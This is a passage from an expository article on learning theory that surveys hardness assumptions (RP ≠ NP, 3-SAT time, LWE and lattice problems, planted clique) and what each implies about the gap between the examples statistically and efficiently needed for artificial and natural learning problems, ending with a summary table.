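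Blanc and colleagues also proved a converse to Pitt and Valiant's observation. Together, the two results show that RP equals NP exactly when efficient learners need only a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, for every class whose rules can be listed by a fast program with access to an NP solver. No assumption weaker than RP ≠ NP would therefore be enough to prove the tradeoff for such classes. But the class in their proof is no more natural than the cryptographic ones, because it consists of small decision trees whose inputs have to contain whole formulas. They suggest decision lists as a more natural class to try.

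### Which version survives October 2026

RP ≠ NP implies only that log d examples are too few, while the efficient learner uses order d. Blanc and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomised algorithms to close this gap. Under that hypothesis, the procedure above shows that a small constant multiple of d examples is too few. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 disprove the hypothesis, because a deterministic algorithm also counts as a randomised one.

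They also had a version in which the efficient learner needs on the order of p(d) examples, for any polynomial p(d) of at least d. This version assumes that some problem whose solutions can be checked in p steps takes 2^(cp) steps to solve, for some constant c > 0. That assumption is also false. Computational Complexity reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new algorithms solve every such problem in 2^(O(p (log log p)³/√log p)) steps.

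The reduction is still correct, so weaker assumptions give nearly the same result. Brunner and colleagues recommend a replacement assumption, and its randomised form is that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(d^(1−δ)) steps for any δ > 0. Under this assumption, an efficient learner needs more than d^(1−δ) examples for every δ > 0, which is close to the d/ε that are enough.

Another option is to replace 3-SAT with Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of ℓ given numbers add up to a target. A solution is a list of ℓ bits that mark which numbers to include, and the construction works the same way. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithms don't improve on earlier ones for Subset Sum, and the best methods still take about 2^(ℓ/2) steps. If Subset Sum does require exponential time, an efficient learner for the corresponding class needs a number of examples proportional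 to ℓ, and the sharp tradeoff holds again.

Blanc and colleagues also extended their theorem to learners that only have to succeed on uniformly distributed inputs, but this version needs the stronger assumptions. The slow learner now uses a number of examples proportional to the length of the problem's description. RP ≠ NP only rules out efficient learners that use logarithmically many examples, so it doesn't prove a gap on its own.

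### Lattice problems

Some problems, intermediate between NP-hardness and the assumptions of 2013, are hard on average if certain other problems are hard in the worst case. The main example is learning with errors (LWE), which has a secret list of ℓ whole numbers modulo q. Each example consists of another such list, chosen at random, and its inner product with the secret, plus a small random error, modulo q. The task is to tell these examples from completely random ones. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) notes that learning parities with noise is the case q = 2.

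A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE, which only has to work on random examples, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates the shortest vectors of every lattice. Approximating them this loosely is not believed to be NP-hard. The assumption that no efficient quantum algorithm can do it concerns arbitrary lattices, so an attack that works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure does not refute it.

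Several natural learning problems are hard under lattice assumptions. Tiegel showed this in 2023 for agnostic learning of halfspaces over dense inputs. Daniely had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from an assumption about random parity equations. In *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024), Tiegel proved hardness for learning intersections of slightly more than log log d halfspaces in d dimensions.

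One way to prove such results starts from a version of LWE with Gaussian inputs, which *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) describes as as hard as worst-case lattice problems. Each example's score along a hidden direction is close to one of many evenly spaced values. These examples get the label 1, and examples from a second distribution, whose scores lie halfway between those values, get the label −1. A polynomial of the score that changes sign between neighbouring values labels nearly all the examples correctly. This polynomial is a halfspace if the learner uses products of the original features as new features. Without a hidden direction, the labels are coin flips, so a learner that beats guessing could be used to solve the lattice problem.

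With about √ℓ values, there are roughly 2^(√ℓ log ℓ) products, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in this number of features takes 2^(O(√ℓ log ℓ)) steps. The proof therefore has to assume that the lattice problem takes longer than that, not just longer than polynomial time. Tiegel's 2024 paper assumes that even quantum algorithms need time exponential in ℓ. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) makes the same assumption and says that disproving it would be a major breakthrough.

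*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) covers juntas, rules that depend on only k of the d features. With k = 20 and a million features, on the order of a million examples are enough in principle, but there are 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20 features to search. If LWE takes exponential time, no learner for juntas with k = log d can run in d^(o(log d/(log log d)²)) steps, while exhaustive search takes d^(O(log d)).

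None of these results is a tradeoff, because LWE stays hard with more examples and extra data would not help.

Sparse linear regression does have an easy range. The label is a weighted sum of k of the d features plus noise. On the order of k log d examples are enough in principle, and ordinary least squares needs on the order of d. Researchers have three kinds of evidence that efficient learners cannot do as well as slow ones:

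- **NP-hardness.** Maleki and colleagues describe a 2014 lower bound by Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan that rests on an NP-hard covering problem. It applies only to learners that return at most k non-zero weights.
- **Lattices.** Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 that finding a sparse solution is hard if worst-case lattice problems are. Their data have strongly correlated features, and the result shows hardness without saying how many examples would make the problem easy.
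- **Sparse PCA.** Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024) gave evidence that efficient learners need about k² examples, even if they may return dense weights. They start from a version of sparse PCA in which the variance along the hidden direction is unusually low. The score along that direction is then always close to zero, so each feature involved is nearly a weighted sum of the k − 1 others. A regression learner could detect this by predicting each feature from the rest.

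### Assumptions against naturalness

RP ≠ NP is the weakest of the assumptions that have not been refuted. It follows from the existence of one-way functions, which in turn follows from the hardness of LWE. The planted clique hypothesis and Feige's hypothesis also imply RP ≠ NP, but neither appears to follow from the hardness of lattice problems or the existence of one-way functions. The last column of the table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where the bound itself is logarithmic.

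| Result | Assumption | Learning problem | Examples needed: in principle / efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanc and colleagues | RP ≠ NP | Artificial | 1/ε / more than log d |
| Blanc and colleagues, repaired sharp version | 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time | Artificial | 1/ε / about d |
| Decatur and colleagues | One-way functions | Artificial | d/ε / p(d)/ε |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | One-way permutations | Artificial, with noise | 1/ε² / more than log d |
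| Servedio | One-way permutations | Special decision lists | 1/ε / d^k/ε |
| Tiegel, Vardi | Lattice problems or LWE take nearly exponential time | Natural: halfspaces, juntas | Polynomial / no polynomial number is enough |
| Gupte and colleagues | Worst-case lattice problems | Natural: sparse regression with correlated features | Hardness only |
| Zhang and colleagues | NP-hardness, slightly strengthened | Natural: sparse regression, sparse answers only | Gap in accuracy |
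| Buhai and colleagues | A variant of sparse PCA is hard | Natural: sparse regression | k / k² |
| Berthet and Rigollet | Planted clique | Natural: sparse PCA | k/θ² / about k²/θ² |
| Daniely and colleagues | Feige's hypothesis | Natural: halfspaces over 3-sparse vectors | d/ε² / more than any constant multiple of d/ε² |
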